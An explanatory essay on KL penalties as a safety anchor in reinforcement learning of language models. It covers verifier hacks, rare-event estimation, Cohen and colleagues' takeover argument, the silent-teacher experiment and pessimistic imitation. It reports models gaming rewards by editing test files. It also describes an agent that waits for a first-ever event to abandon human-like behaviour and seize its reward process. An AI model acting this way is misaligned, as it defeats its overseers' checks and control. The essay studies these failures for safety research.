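A reward that is always 0 or 1 cannot be heavy-tailed. Many developers now use such rewards to train models on mathematics and programming, where a program called a verifier checks the answer or runs tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study what happens when the verifier accepts some wrong answers, which they call hacks.

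In one experiment, researchers trained the small model Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a misleading hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. They first trained the model on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but would pass the verifier, and 40% would fail it. After reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct.

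If the model started with the same mixture as its examples, making this behaviour nearly universal requires a divergence of only about 1.1 nats per answer, because it already happens 30% of the time. Moya and colleagues show that, under idealised training, a penalty keeps the divergence below the gain in reward divided by β. With a starting acceptance rate of 60% and a β of 0.1, that limit is 4 nats, well above the 1.1 nats this failure requires.

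The exact solution would not favour hacks over correct answers, because it multiplies the probability of both by the same factor. But the reward doesn't favour correct answers either, and real training can drift towards whichever kind is easier to learn. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. Moya and colleagues prove that a method using only the verifier's judgements and the model's own probabilities cannot guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct answers. Checking some accepted answers for correctness supplied the missing information. When the researchers checked a quarter of them and used the results in training, 95.2% of the answers were correct.

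### Finding the base model's chance of a bad outcome

All these limits depend on how likely the bad event is under the base model. Moya and colleagues make the same point about hacks, which are guaranteed to stay unlikely only if they were unlikely under the reference model and the divergence is also small.

How accurately developers need to know this chance depends on the method. If they believe it is 1 in 1,000,000 but it is really 1 in 100,000, a 1-nat budget allows a chance of up to 11.8% instead of 9.5%, which hardly matters. Under the best penalised policy, with a β of 0.1 and a reward advantage of 1, the event's probability is 18% instead of 2.2%. For a quantilizer, the limit is ten times higher.

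The chance can be measured by sampling, but showing with 95% confidence that an event is rarer than one in a million takes about 3 million samples in which it never occurs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that need less computation. They tested these on transformers with one, two or four layers, which are tiny by current standards, using inputs made of randomly chosen tokens. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. They measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion samples, chose tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and gave each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

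One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs that are more likely to produce the target token, then gives each a lower weight to correct for the biased selection. The other, activation extrapolation, estimates the token's rate from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. The best version splits each internal state into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,536 observations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was generally more accurate. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, which is hard if a harmful behaviour has an obscure trigger.

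In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, because it wrongly assumes the two parts are independent. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted their estimates using the known true rates, which nobody would have for a real model.

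Parulekar and Liu's method divides a rare event into a series of less rare steps. For example, if an internal state has a 10% chance of passing each of six thresholds, given that it passed the previous one, its chance of passing all six is one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat the best earlier one on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could score better because it tends to overestimate, which may be preferable when the event is a catastrophe.

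These results are encouraging, but they concern single tokens in very small models, with inputs drawn at random from a precisely defined distribution. Estimating how often a large model would deceive someone over a long task is much harder, partly because there is no agreed distribution of inputs.

### Who still uses a KL penalty

KL penalties remain typical in training on human preferences, often with a fine-tuned model as the reference (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this reference supplies fluency, the ability to follow instructions and a baseline for what a reasonable reply looks like. A policy close to this reference may therefore still be some distance from the base model.

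Opinions differ on whether the protection outweighs its drawbacks. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) warns that training without any constraint often leads to incoherent output, but that a KL penalty can keep a policy from reaching the best solution. Lambert reports that developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty to improve learning. The developers of TMax, a 2026 recipe for training agents that use a computer's command line, found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to zero.

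The two-outcome inequality helps explain why a tight limit is especially restrictive for reasoning models. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies it to correct solutions of mathematical problems instead of harmful events. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, raising its success rate to 90% requires a divergence of at least 5.9 nats on that problem. The same divergence would also allow the probability of a one-in-a-million harmful act to rise to about 48%. KL divergence depends on how much the probabilities change, regardless of whether the behaviour is useful or harmful, so a limit tight enough to prevent that rise would also prevent the improvement in problem-solving.

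Developers have another reason to drop the penalty when a verifier provides the reward, because Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to over-optimisation than those from reward models. How prone they are depends on the verifier, as the digits experiment shows.

For agents, Lambert says that interest has moved to a different kind of drift. During long tasks, the version of the model that generates the text can differ slightly from the version being trained, which makes learning unstable. In TMax, this instability was absent below five turns and increased after about ten. Newer methods limit the difference between the two versions. Because both versions change during training, this limit can stabilise learning without restricting how far the final model moves from the base model.

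## What is lost when the trusted model is only an imitation

The limits in the previous section depend on the base model's own chance of a bad outcome. But a base model at best imitates the people whose conduct developers trust. It can be far more likely than they are to do something terrible, and reinforcement learning can exploit the difference. Cohen and colleagues described this problem in 2024, in a paper published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025.

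### Close to the imitator, far from the people

A policy and the trusted people can both be very close to the imitator in KL divergence and infinitely far from each other, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Ordinary distances do: if two houses are each within a kilometre of the same church, they are at most two kilometres apart.

Cohen and colleagues prove this with an example in which there is one act that the trusted people never perform. The imitator performs it with some small probability, and the policy behaves exactly like the imitator. If that probability is 0.5%, the divergences are

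KL(people || imitator) = ln(1/0.995) ≈ 0.005 nats

KL(policy || imitator) = 0

KL(policy || people) = infinite

Safety depends on KL(policy || people), which neither pretraining nor a KL penalty controls. Pretraining reduces KL(people || imitator), and the penalty limits KL(policy || imitator). If the policy gives any probability to an act that people would never take, KL(policy || people) is infinite. A more accurate imitator would not make it finite unless the imitator's probability for that act were exactly zero.

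The policy in this example performs the act no more often than the imitator does, which may be harmless. Problems arise when a reward favours the act. Suppose people perform it once in a billion times, while the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. That error adds only about 0.001 nats to the imitator's log loss. A policy that always performs the act diverges from the people by 20.7 nats, but the penalty covers only its 6.9-nat divergence from the imitator.

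### How an ideal imitator prices a change of behaviour

Theorem 1 in the paper shows that, in new situations, even an ideal imitator with plenty of data gives probability to things that people never do.

The imitator in the theorem is the ideal Bayesian one described earlier, which considers every computable account of human behaviour. Each account, or hypothesis, is a computer program that gives a probability to every possible next action. The imitator averages these predictions in a Bayesian mixture:

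ξ(action | history) = Σ w(ν | history) × ν(action | history)

Here ξ is the imitator, ν is one hypothesis, and w(ν | history) is the weight of that hypothesis given the history so far. A hypothesis whose program is L bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−L). This method is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. No program can compute it exactly, but theorists use it as a model of an extremely careful predictor.

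Trusted people take the first actions in the history, and then the agent takes over. At some point an event E happens for the first time. E can be anything a program can recognise from the history, such as a company's bank balance passing ten million dollars. The data contains no example of what people do after E.

Now take any hypothesis ν and alter its program. The altered program behaves exactly like ν until E has happened. After that, it searches for a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward and follows it. Cohen and colleagues show that the alteration makes the program longer by at most

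D = K(E) + K(U) + K(v × ξ(history)) + d bits

K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises the event, and K(U) is the length of the shortest one that calculates the reward. The third term covers a number used in the search to check whether a policy is good enough, where v is the target reward. The constant d covers the remaining code: a search through possible futures, Bayes' rule and a few if statements.

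Since the altered program is at most D bits longer, it starts with at least 2^(−D) times the weight of the original. Until E happens, the two make identical predictions, so the data cannot change the ratio between their weights. Every hypothesis has an altered version, and the weights of the originals add up to 1, so the altered versions together have a weight of at least 2^(−D) when E occurs. From then on, they all predict the same reward-seeking policy, π*. For any sequence of actions after E,

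ξ(actions) ≥ 2^(−D) × π*(actions)

and therefore

KL(π* || ξ) ≤ D × ln 2 nats

If D is 20, for example, the altered versions have about a millionth of the weight, and the divergence is at most 13.9 nats. (The printed theorem divides D by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives 28.9 nats. That is still a valid upper limit, but it is about twice as loose as the proof allows.)

#### Why time and data make so little difference

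The limit is the same whether the agent takes ten more actions or ten million, because it is penalised for the change of behaviour only once, just as the forecaster at the unfamiliar office building was penalised only once for the shoe rule.

More human data from before E doesn't help either, because it leaves the ratio between the weights unchanged. The number that stops the search does depend on the history, and Cohen and colleagues admit that its length is harder to interpret. But this length need not grow quickly. If the history has a total surprisal of a trillion bits and the policy has to earn at least half of the highest possible reward, about 50 bits are enough to specify a suitable number, and doubling the history adds only about one more bit.

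However, 50 bits are already 35 nats, and d could be much larger. Cohen and colleagues call it small, but 100 bytes of code would be 800 bits, or 555 nats. The true divergence may be lower than the theorem's limit, but whether the limit itself is reassuring or alarming depends on the period each divergence budget covers. The theorem treats the agent's life as one long episode, so an agent allowed 0.001 nats per token could save up 555 nats over 555,000 tokens. If each task of 10,000 tokens has a separate budget instead, the same rate allows only 10 nats per task.

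The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. The result is alarming only if near-maximal reward is a bad outcome. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is plausible for very capable agents, because the surest way to keep earning the highest reward may be to take control of the process that provides it and stop people from interfering.

### Why simple first-ever events never run out

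If new events became more complex as the history grew, K(E) would increase and the limit would rise. Cohen and colleagues prove in Proposition 2 (the theorem about simple new events described earlier) that the complexity of the simplest event still to come does grow, but too slowly to offer much protection.

The proof uses the agent's clock. The event "step T has arrived" first happens at step T, and describing it takes about as many bits as describing the number T. The simplest future event is therefore at most about as complex as the simplest number the clock has not yet reached. There is always a simple number ahead, because even enormous numbers can have very short descriptions. A trillion can be written as 10¹², and 10^(10^10) takes only a few more symbols.

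The proof does not guarantee that the opportunity will come within any realistic lifetime, though. It might not come until step 10^(10^10), which is too late for an agent that has just passed step one trillion. To argue that it would come sooner, Cohen and colleagues rely on everyday experience. They ask readers to compare the simplest new event of the past month with the simplest one from their second month of life. The recent event is probably harder to describe, but a sentence may still be enough.

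### A teacher who learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether a real policy would exploit an imitator in this way. Their policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral-8x7B, a base model they considered close to the state of the art, played the student. After each student reply, a small separate model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the policy received that score as its reward. The episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the reference model for the KL divergence.

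The researchers first tried an ordinary KL penalty but found no suitable strength. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning anything. They therefore built a fixed KL budget into the policy. For each token, a network with a single trainable layer adjusted Mixtral's probabilities and set how much of the episode's remaining budget to use. The budget rose gradually to its full value over the first half of the 6 million training steps.

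They trained three policies with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others, which they took as a sign of insufficient training.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring model gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Silent exchanges take very few tokens, so the policy could collect many of these half-rewards before the episode ended. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more of them. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the policy to change the spacing or make every reply empty, but it used almost all of the budget to move towards silence and partly succeeded.

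A large share of the divergence came from the first few replies. After several silent exchanges, Mixtral assigned silence a high probability, so the policy could stay silent while adding almost no divergence. This is the one-off increase in divergence described in Theorem 1, although it could equally come from base models' general tendency to continue a repeated pattern.

The researchers then had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare the teachers' behaviour in pairs of transcripts. In each cell below, the first percentage is the share of comparisons won by the first teacher named in the row:

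| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats vs base model | 11.3% vs 88.7% | 4.0% vs 96.0% |
| 10 nats vs base model | 15.3% vs 84.7% | 29.0% vs 71.0% |
| 20 nats vs 10 nats | 17.7% vs 82.3% | 14.3% vs 85.7% |

The teacher became worse and simpler as the budget grew. The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points, so the pattern is clear.

Finally, the researchers retrained the policies on episodes of 512 tokens instead of 256, keeping the total budgets the same. This halved the average divergence per token, but the teacher gave empty replies about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats and more often with 20. Budgets of 10 nats over 256 tokens and 20 nats over 512 both average 0.04 nats per token, but the policy with the larger total gave empty replies more often.

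### How rare is a silent teacher?

The experiment controlled how far the policies moved from Mixtral but did not measure how far they moved from people, because nobody has counted how often human teachers in such transcripts repeatedly say nothing. Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations would have a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They infer that the policy was probably more than 10 nats from people, even though it was at most 10 nats from Mixtral.

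The conclusion may well be right, but the estimate is weaker than it looks. The factor of 22,000 applies only to behaviour that the policy shows in every episode, and the policies with 10 nats were only partly successful. If a policy fell silent in half of its episodes, then by the two-outcome inequality from the previous section, people would have to fall silent in fewer than about 1 in 2 billion episodes for silence alone to put the policy more than 10 nats from them. The policies with 20 nats were silent more consistently, but 20 nats correspond to a factor of 485 million.

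Mixtral also learned from text, which may include blank worksheets, unused templates and faulty transcripts that list the speakers' names with nothing between them. These blanks do not record a teacher staying silent, but a model that predicted such pages correctly would still give repeated empty replies some probability. The experiment therefore cannot show whether Mixtral predicts its training text badly, or predicts it well but is a poor guide to human behaviour. This makes little difference to the safety argument, because limited divergence from Mixtral did not keep the policy close to a normal teacher in either case.

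### Do language models hedge like the ideal imitator?

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic. They argue that it formalises very careful and open-minded reasoning, so if it has a problem, real systems may develop the same problem as they become more careful.

Researchers disagree about how similar neural networks are to Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues cite the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who has argued that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) makes a related case for language models. But *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out that there is no general mathematical equivalence, because Solomonoff induction averages over programs while a transformer combines learned representations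 of its context. The studies listed in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) also give mixed evidence on whether networks have any built-in preference for simplicity.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) tests a property central to Theorem 1. If a mixture gives some simple predictor a weight of 10%, the mixture's total surprisal can exceed that predictor's by at most log₂(10), or 3.32 bits, however long the sequence. The same reasoning limits the penalty for π* to D bits. Zenil and colleagues gave 26 models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, sequences of digits from a known set of programs and compared them with a simple predictor based on counts of earlier digits. After 24 digits, the best model's total surprisal was 4.5 bits higher than this predictor's, the median model's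 was 36.5 bits higher and the worst model's was 128 bits higher.

Over 256 digits, the three best models' gap behind the simple predictor levelled off at 7 to 13 bits, while other models kept falling further behind. Zenil and colleagues conclude that language models do not estimate Solomonoff induction, but the three best models did behave like a mixture in that their gap levelled off. The models that kept falling behind showed no sign of the fixed limit on the gap that the theorem requires.

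Models match Bayesian prediction more closely when the prior comes from the training data instead of program length. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained small transformers on artificial sequences from known families of random processes and calculated what a Bayesian predictor that knew the family would do. The transformers came close to that predictor even on sequences from outside the family. In one such test, the Bayesian calculation gave a lasting excess loss of 2.237 bits per token, and the transformer's was 2.309.

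In another test, the process generating the sequence changed partway through, which had never happened in training. The ideal imitator in Theorem 1 would already give some probability to many such changes, so each would add to its loss only once. The transformer was still losing about 0.35 extra bits per token nearly 800 tokens after the change, almost exactly as Feder and Urbanke had predicted for a Bayesian predictor that assumed no changes. Whether a transformer adapts readily to a sudden change of behaviour therefore seems to depend on whether it was trained on such changes. Ordinary text contains many, such as when an account is hacked or a loyal butler turns out to be the murderer, so a large base model has probably learned to allow for some.

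Transformers can also favour simple explanations without giving them a higher prior weight. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) uses a prior that treats simple and complex processes as equally likely. The complex processes have more parameters to fit, so they predict a sequence less well when a simple process explains it.

Some evidence counts against language models being Bayesian predictors of any kind. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests a rule that Bayesian predictors must obey when the order of the data doesn't matter. If such a predictor gives the next coin flip a 60% chance of heads, then the average of its possible later predictions, weighted by the probability it gives each outcome, must also be 60%. The language models broke this rule in several experiments, so Theorem 1 does not apply to them as it stands. A weaker version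 of the argument could still hold, because it needs only a model that gives a high enough probability to a whole sequence of some simple, inhuman behaviour, as Mixtral did with silence.

### Are high-reward policies simple?

In Theorem 1, a near-optimal policy is simple because "search for the actions that earn the most reward" is a short program. Running that program could take an astronomical amount of computation, but Solomonoff induction ignores computation time. A language model does only a limited amount of calculation for each token, so it may be unable to predict the moves of a brilliant strategy. Each of those moves would then add to the divergence.

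The teacher's silence was probably close to the best strategy for that reward, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that its optimality was not what made it simple, since saying nothing is simple whatever the reward. They therefore regard the link between optimality and simplicity as untested. They see some support for the rest of the argument, because Mixtral had not ruled out behaviour that people would avoid and reinforcement learning amplified it.

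Many exploits are simple because the same trick works on every problem. A model that learns to edit the file that checks its answers can make that edit every time, whereas honest solutions differ from one problem to the next. A policy that exploits a flawed reward may therefore be much simpler than one that does the job well, even if the best policy of all is very complex.

### Can an agent find a first-ever event?

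New events are easy to find. For a model whose training data ends in 2026, the first message dated 2027 is a new event that takes few bits to describe. Base models presumably don't start behaving strangely whenever a new year begins, so they must give little weight to the hypothesis that people's behaviour will change then. Reinforcement learning could increase that weight, but only if the policy first produced the rewarded behaviour by chance or reached it in small steps.

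An agent can imitate people for as long as it likes without using any of its budget, then use the whole budget after something new has happened. It may also be able to bring about a new event while using little of the budget, because the divergence in the theorem counts only the agent's actions and not what it observes. For example, opening a news site is an ordinary human action, and the front page may well report something that has never happened before.

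An agent's knowledge of what earns reward often carries over to new situations more easily than its knowledge of how people behave. A chess program can recognise checkmate even after a series of moves that no human would play, so it still has a clear goal but little basis for predicting what a person would do next. A sceptic could object that an agent can exploit a new situation only if it can predict rewards there, and that its knowledge of normal behaviour might then carry over too. This objection has some force against Theorem 1, in which one ideal predictor forecasts both the people and their environment.

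In the teacher experiment, the policy created an unusual context by falling silent, and Mixtral then adapted to it. This involved no first-ever event, and it may be the more realistic danger for current models, since any policy can write its own context.

### Later tests of the penalty

Cohen and colleagues ran a small experiment, with one base model, one opening transcript, one reward and results from six policies. Their criticism doesn't apply directly to models trained without a KL penalty, but these models also lack whatever protection the penalty gives. GLM-4.5 is one such model, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

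Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty on more tasks and, in *Right in the Right Way*, call it "weak and unreliable" for preserving human-like behaviour. In one test, a model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle in code but could also pass by altering the file that tested the code. The model cheated more than 96% of the time when β was 0, 0.001 or 0.01. In a story-writing task, more than half of the model's stories had an ominous tone after reinforcement learning, compared with 10% of human stories. A stronger penalty kept the stories somewhat closer to human ones but reduced the gain in quality.

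The cheating result is less striking than it sounds. Before reinforcement learning, the model had learned from another AI model's solutions, 10% of which already cheated. If the reference model cheated at that rate, the trained model could always cheat while diverging from it by only 2.3 nats. At a β of 0.01, the penalty would be 0.023, compared with a reward of 1 for passing the test. A simpler explanation than the one Damani and colleagues give is therefore that cheating was not improbable under the reference model and the penalty was too weak to matter. They suggest that the penalty failed because it acts on single tokens, whereas cheating is a property of the whole output, but the divergences at each token add up to the divergence of the whole output.

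*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) offers a cleaner test, because its starting model never cheated in the evaluation. After reinforcement learning on coding tasks without a penalty, the model cheated 49.8% of the time under the prompt that matched its training. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the cheating, but accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's, so most of the intended benefit of training was lost. This result is consistent with Cohen and colleagues' claim that preventing unwanted behaviour takes a fairly tight limit, and it shows that such a limit can work.

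In a LessWrong discussion, *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, one participant suggests that the penalty mostly affects individual sentences, stopping a model from writing gibberish but hardly constraining its plans. The model can therefore produce pages of natural prose that lead to a blatant exploit. The person who asked the question is more optimistic, because modern training methods limit how much a policy changes in each update. This should make a wildly unexpected strategy less likely unless similar ones have already succeeded. Limiting each update would not have stopped the silent teacher, who could learn to say a little less each time.

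## Anchors that do not rely on the base model's probability alone

The silent teacher could exploit Mixtral because an imitator gives some probability to things that people would not do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a more cautious method, usually called pessimistic imitation. The imitator keeps every plausible model of the person it is imitating and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns. With the remaining probability, it asks the person what to do.

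### The lowest plausible probability

Suppose an imitator has three equally plausible models of a demonstrator who must choose between two actions:

| | Action A | Action B | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Model 3 | 1 | 0 | |
| Average of the models | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the models' probabilities, so it takes action B one time in six, even if model 3 is correct and the demonstrator would never take it. Averaging makes an action possible if even one odd model gives it some probability, whereas taking the minimum rules the action out if any model gives it zero probability.

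The imitator ranks its models by their weight given the evidence so far, and counts a model as plausible if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those above it. The forecaster at the unfamiliar office building sees a 0.1% chance of a rule that makes everyone take off their shoes. If α is 0.01, an imitator with her beliefs drops the model with this rule and keeps its shoes on. If α is 0.0001, it keeps both the model with the rule and the one without. These disagree completely, so both actions get a probability of zero and the imitator always asks. But if every plausible model gives taking off one's shoes a probability of 0.001, the imitator does it at that rate and never asks. Pessimistic imitation therefore treats a rare act differently from an uncertain guess, even when an ordinary imitator would give both the same probability.

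### What the guarantee covers

If the true model of the demonstrator is among those the imitator keeps, the pessimistic probability of an action is never higher than the demonstrator's own. For any policy π, it follows that

KL(π || pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π || demonstrator)

In their paper on KL penalties, Cohen and colleagues prove that a KL budget measured from a pessimistic imitator is at least as strict as one measured from the people it imitates. They recommend using pessimistic imitators as base policies, which they describe as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

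The previous section gave the example of an act that people perform once in a billion times. A policy that always performs this act would diverge from a pessimistic imitator by at least 20.7 nats, instead of 6.9. The altered programs in Theorem 1 also no longer help the policy, because adding a model to the set cannot raise the minimum.

The true model remains in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. This requires the true model to be one of the candidates. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit that this is often unrealistic, since any computational model of a person will differ from the person. Developers would also have to set α well below w without knowing w.

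Pessimistic imitation addresses miscalibration, but not the gap between common and acceptable conduct. If an accountant pads her expense claims, a pessimistic imitator will pad them too when its uncertainty about her behaviour is low, and query her when it is high. It also does not correct errors in the reward, so a policy can still make a rare harmful act more common while staying within its KL limit.

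### How often it has to ask

An imitator that always asked would be perfectly safe but useless. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests become rarer, in the sense that the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities over an infinite lifetime is finite. An imitator that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would satisfy this condition. It would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and would keep asking after that, but less and less often.

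In one illustration of the method, an imitator learns to copy a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and the agent includes each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. This gives about half a million (3¹²) possible models of the agent. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly come from the wrong distribution. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left.

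This does not follow from the theorem alone. With the example's α of 10⁻¹⁴ and equal starting weights, the theorem's upper limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the imitator could ask at every step throughout any agency's lifetime without exceeding it. The safety bound is much tighter, limiting the chance of ever dropping the true model to about 5 in a billion.

A policy trained with a pessimistic imitator as its reference also needs to be able to ask a human for help. In the example with three models, a policy that had to choose A or B would diverge by at least ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, on that decision, and would soon use up a small divergence budget. Cohen and colleagues accept that this continuing need for human help may be a serious drawback. They also expect the method to produce decently superhuman performance at best, because it rules out radically inhuman strategies, including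 good ones.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes another way to make an agent cautious. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the Bayesian agent believes that a reward of −L, a large negative number, is also possible. Suppose the agent reliably earns 0.9 and considers a new scheme that would probably earn 1 but has a 1% chance of −100. The scheme's expected reward is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is less than 0.9, so the agent keeps to what it knows. When its predicted reward falls below a threshold, a trusted mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy never brings about a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has done so. This addresses the first-ever events in Theorem 1, but again for an idealised reasoner.

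Current models can ask for help, but they may not do so by default. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested two models that plan robot actions on 1,000 tasks from a benchmark of abstention, or declining to act. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 abstained on 18% of tasks and GPT-5.4 Mini on 15%. When the prompt presented abstaining as a valid choice, the rates rose to 91% and 88%. Such a large increase from one instruction suggests that the models could often recognise a reason to stop. But their requests for help come from following a prompt rather than from a calculation over plausible models, so the theorems do not apply to them.

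### Ensembles of real models

Nobody can run the pessimistic imitator in the theorems, and Cohen and colleagues regard finding a practical approximation as an open problem. They hesitate to recommend the obvious candidate, an ensemble of separately trained models, where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important possibility. If three models trained on similar text all give an act a probability of 0.001, the minimum across them is also 0.001, even if people never do it.

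The closest recent work is by Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. Their method assumes that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which. It picks a model at random, draws a reply and accepts the reply with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities for that reply) / (average of all k probabilities)

If the method rejects the reply, it tries again, and it abstains after R rejected attempts. With s and R both set to 1, it produces each reply with a probability equal to the lowest that any model assigns to it, and abstains with the remaining probability. This is the pessimistic rule applied to whole replies.

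Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any definition of "unsafe", the chance of an unsafe reply is at most R times the average chance among the s safest models, where R is the number of attempts allowed. More attempts make the method abstain less often but weaken the guarantee. In the example with three models and s = 1, going from one attempt to three lowers the abstention rate from 40% to 6.4% and triples the limit on risk.

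One test of consensus sampling used an image generator with three sources. Two were ordinary, and the third invisibly hid a made-up credit card number in each image. Choosing a source at random returned an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one in 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. This was an easy case because the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly.

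Separately trained language models agree much less, and Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation. Suppose an ensemble applies the pessimistic rule at every token, and the lowest probabilities add up to 98% each time. It would finish a 100-token answer without asking for help 13% of the time, but a 1,000-token answer only about twice in a billion attempts. Much of the disagreement would be about wording rather than conduct. The method is more promising for short answers and yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a transfer.

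A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), describes a method that tracks which models seem unsafe for a particular task and excludes them from the decision. Consensus sampling can correct an error in one model's probabilities, and can block misconduct if enough of the other models avoid it. But if all the models have learned that people commonly exaggerate on dating profiles, the profiles produced by consensus will exaggerate too.

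### Limiting the situations a policy reaches

Another group of methods keeps an ordinary base policy but changes how closeness to it is measured. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares policies by their occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of situations it reaches, usually together with the actions it takes there.

One of their examples is a simulated insulin pump for a patient with diabetes. The true reward reflects the patient's health, but the training reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the base policy in each action, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Constraining the total KL divergence over an episode would limit this drift, but keeping the average per step small does not, for the reasons given earlier about long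 tasks.

Laidlaw and colleagues also replace KL divergence with χ² divergence, which averages the probability ratio minus 1 instead of the ratio's logarithm. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 1 in 100 gives a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats but a χ² divergence of about 100. A χ² limit of 1 would keep that event's probability below about 0.1%, while a KL limit of 1 nat would allow it to reach 9.5%.

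Their main theorem assumes that the training reward and the true reward have a correlation of r in the situations that the base policy reaches. If improvements are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, then

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × ( improvement in training reward − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) )

If r is 0.8, a policy with a χ² divergence of 1 that improves the training reward by 0.8 must improve the true reward by at least (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.25. If its divergence were 4, the training reward would have to improve by more than 1.2 for the theorem to guarantee any benefit.

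Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in four simulations. These are the median true rewards, with the best penalty weight for each method (higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands):

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
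| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward, no penalty | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The penalty on situations worked best where small changes accumulate, as in the glucose simulation. But choosing the best weight required the true reward, which real developers do not have. In a chat with a single reply, the reply is the only action, so limiting situations is the same as limiting actions. The method could matter more for agents that take many steps.

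#### When the penalty also blocks improvement

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, argue that often no weight on the penalty for diverging from a reference policy will work. Suppose a safe reference policy earns a reward of 0, a genuinely better policy earns 10 at a divergence of 5, and a cheating policy earns 20 at a divergence of 6. The better policy beats the reference only if the weight is below 10/5 = 2, and beats the cheating policy only if the weight is above (20 − 10)/(6 − 5) = 10, so no weight achieves both.

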